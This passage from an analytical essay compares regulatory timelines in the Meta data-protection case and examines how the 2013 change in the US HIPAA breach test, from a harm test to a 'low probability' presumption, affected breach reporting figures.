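| Complaints (May 2018) to the DPC's draft (October 2021) | About 3 years and 4 months |
| Draft to the Board's binding decisions (December 2022) | About 14 months |
| Binding decisions to the DPC's final decisions | 26 days |

The Board's guidelines on contracts had been final since October 2019, so Meta and the DPC had known for three years that most other regulators rejected the reading. But because the guidelines weren't binding, Meta could keep relying on that reading until the case was over. The emergency procedure in 2023 took less than four months, although by then the Court of Justice had already settled the main legal question.

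This suggests that a deadline for the lead regulator would save more time than a faster review. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that generally limits such investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The DPC took about 40 months to produce its draft, so even the extended limit would have brought the review forward by more than a year. The deadline will help less if a regulator meets it by closing difficult cases early, because other regulators would then have a less complete record to work from.

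### When a hospital has to tell its patients about a breach

In the United States, hospitals, doctors and health insurers decide for themselves whether a leak of patient records is serious enough to report. A 2009 law requires them to notify the patients and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) of a "breach", which the law defines as an unauthorised use or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of the records. HHS publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people.

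HHS had to write rules quickly, and its first version took effect in September 2009. It counted a leak as a breach only if the leak posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. HHS wanted to match many state laws and to avoid sending patients too many notices about trivial events. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar worry about burying shareholders in trivial information. But the statute does not mention harm, and some members of Congress told HHS that the test went against their intent.

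In its final rule, HHS (2013) counted about 60 public comments in favour of the harm test, including many from healthcare providers and insurers, and about ten against it, mostly from members of Congress and consumer groups. Supporters argued that the company should judge the incident because it knew the incident best. Opponents said the test set the threshold for notification too high and left companies too much discretion. According to Bloomberg BNA, HHS had nearly finished a final rule in 2010 when it withdrew the rule from White House review.

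In January 2013 HHS sided in part with the minority, explaining that some people might have read the harm test as a much higher threshold than it had intended. HHS attributed the problem to its own wording and did not accuse companies of bad faith. The rule is therefore stronger evidence that narrow readings were a concern than that companies had chosen them to save money.

Under the new test, which companies had to follow from September 2013, every unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach unless the company demonstrates a "low probability" that someone has compromised the data. Colorado's proposed presumption about hiring software works in a similar way. The company must consider at least four factors:

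- what kind of information it was, and whether it could identify the patient;
- who received or used it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the company has reduced the risk.

Suppose a clinic mails a patient's test results to a stranger, who opens the letter and phones to report the mistake. Under the old test, the clinic could conclude that an honest stranger was unlikely to cause significant harm. Under the new one, it has to start from the fact that the stranger read the results. HHS contrasts this with a fax that reaches the wrong doctor, who destroys it and tells the clinic. The clinic may then be able to show a low probability that the information was compromised, because the doctor also has a duty to protect patients' privacy.

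The new factors are easier for an investigator to check, because whether someone opened a letter is a fact about the past, while harm to a patient's reputation has to be predicted. The presumption also changes how much work it takes to decide. A clinic may notify patients without assessing the risk, so if a proper written assessment takes three hours and a letter takes 20 minutes, sending the letter will often be less work.

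But the company still makes the first decision, and "low probability" is vague too. HHS turned down a proposal to have an independent organisation assess each incident. The company must keep records that justify not notifying patients, but a patient who never hears of a leak has no reason to ask for them. Waldman's interviews with privacy staff who turned legal duties into forms suggest that the records don't guarantee a careful assessment either.

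### What happened to breach reports

Breach reports are now far more common than they were under the harm test. There were 25,705 reports of smaller breaches, those affecting fewer than 500 people, in 2011 and 21,194 in 2012, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2014). HHS received 458 reports of larger breaches in those two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 Key Findings from HHS' Latest Data Breach Report*. The trade publication HIPAA Journal gives the figures for 2020 to 2024, when the presumption applied.

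| Yearly average | 2011–2012, harm test | 2020–2024, presumption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of smaller breaches | 23,450 | 67,332 | 2.9 times |
| Reports of larger breaches | 229 | 657 | 2.9 times |
| Smaller breaches reported for each larger one | 102 | 102 | None |

The change in wording probably did not cause most of this increase of tens of thousands of reports a year. The new test should have mattered most for smaller breaches, because a company could easily dismiss one misdirected letter under the old harm test, whereas a stolen laptop with the records of 5,000 patients would usually have met it. If the new wording had caused most of the increase, reports of smaller breaches should have risen much faster than reports of larger ones, but both rose by the same factor.

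The similarity may be a coincidence, because larger breaches increased for a separate reason, the growth of hacking. Theft caused 53 percent of them in 2011 and 2012, but by 2021 hacking and other computer incidents caused 75 percent, according to the email security company Paubox. Hacking probably explains less of the rise in smaller breaches, many of which are more like the misdirected letter, so the new rule may have had a real effect on them.

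Other things changed too. From September 2013, companies that handle records for hospitals and insurers became directly liable for violating many of the same privacy and security rules, which gave them a stronger reason to look for leaks. Public awareness may also have grown. Complaints about health privacy rose by 24 percent in 2013, to 12,974, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*, although most of that year came before companies had to apply the new test. The office investigates every larger breach, and it opened 257 of these reviews in 2013, only 12 percent more than the average number of reports in the previous two years.

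The figures also vary without any change in the rules, since reports of smaller breaches fell by 18 percent between 2011 and 2012. Comparing 2012 with 2020 cannot show whether reports rose suddenly in late 2013 or gradually over the eight years. A better test would be to count smaller breaches by the month in which they occurred, from 2012 to 2014. Hacking and public awareness grew gradually, so a jump in September 2013 would suggest that the new rules had an effect. But the presumption and the new liability began in the same month, so the test could not show how much of the jump came from each.
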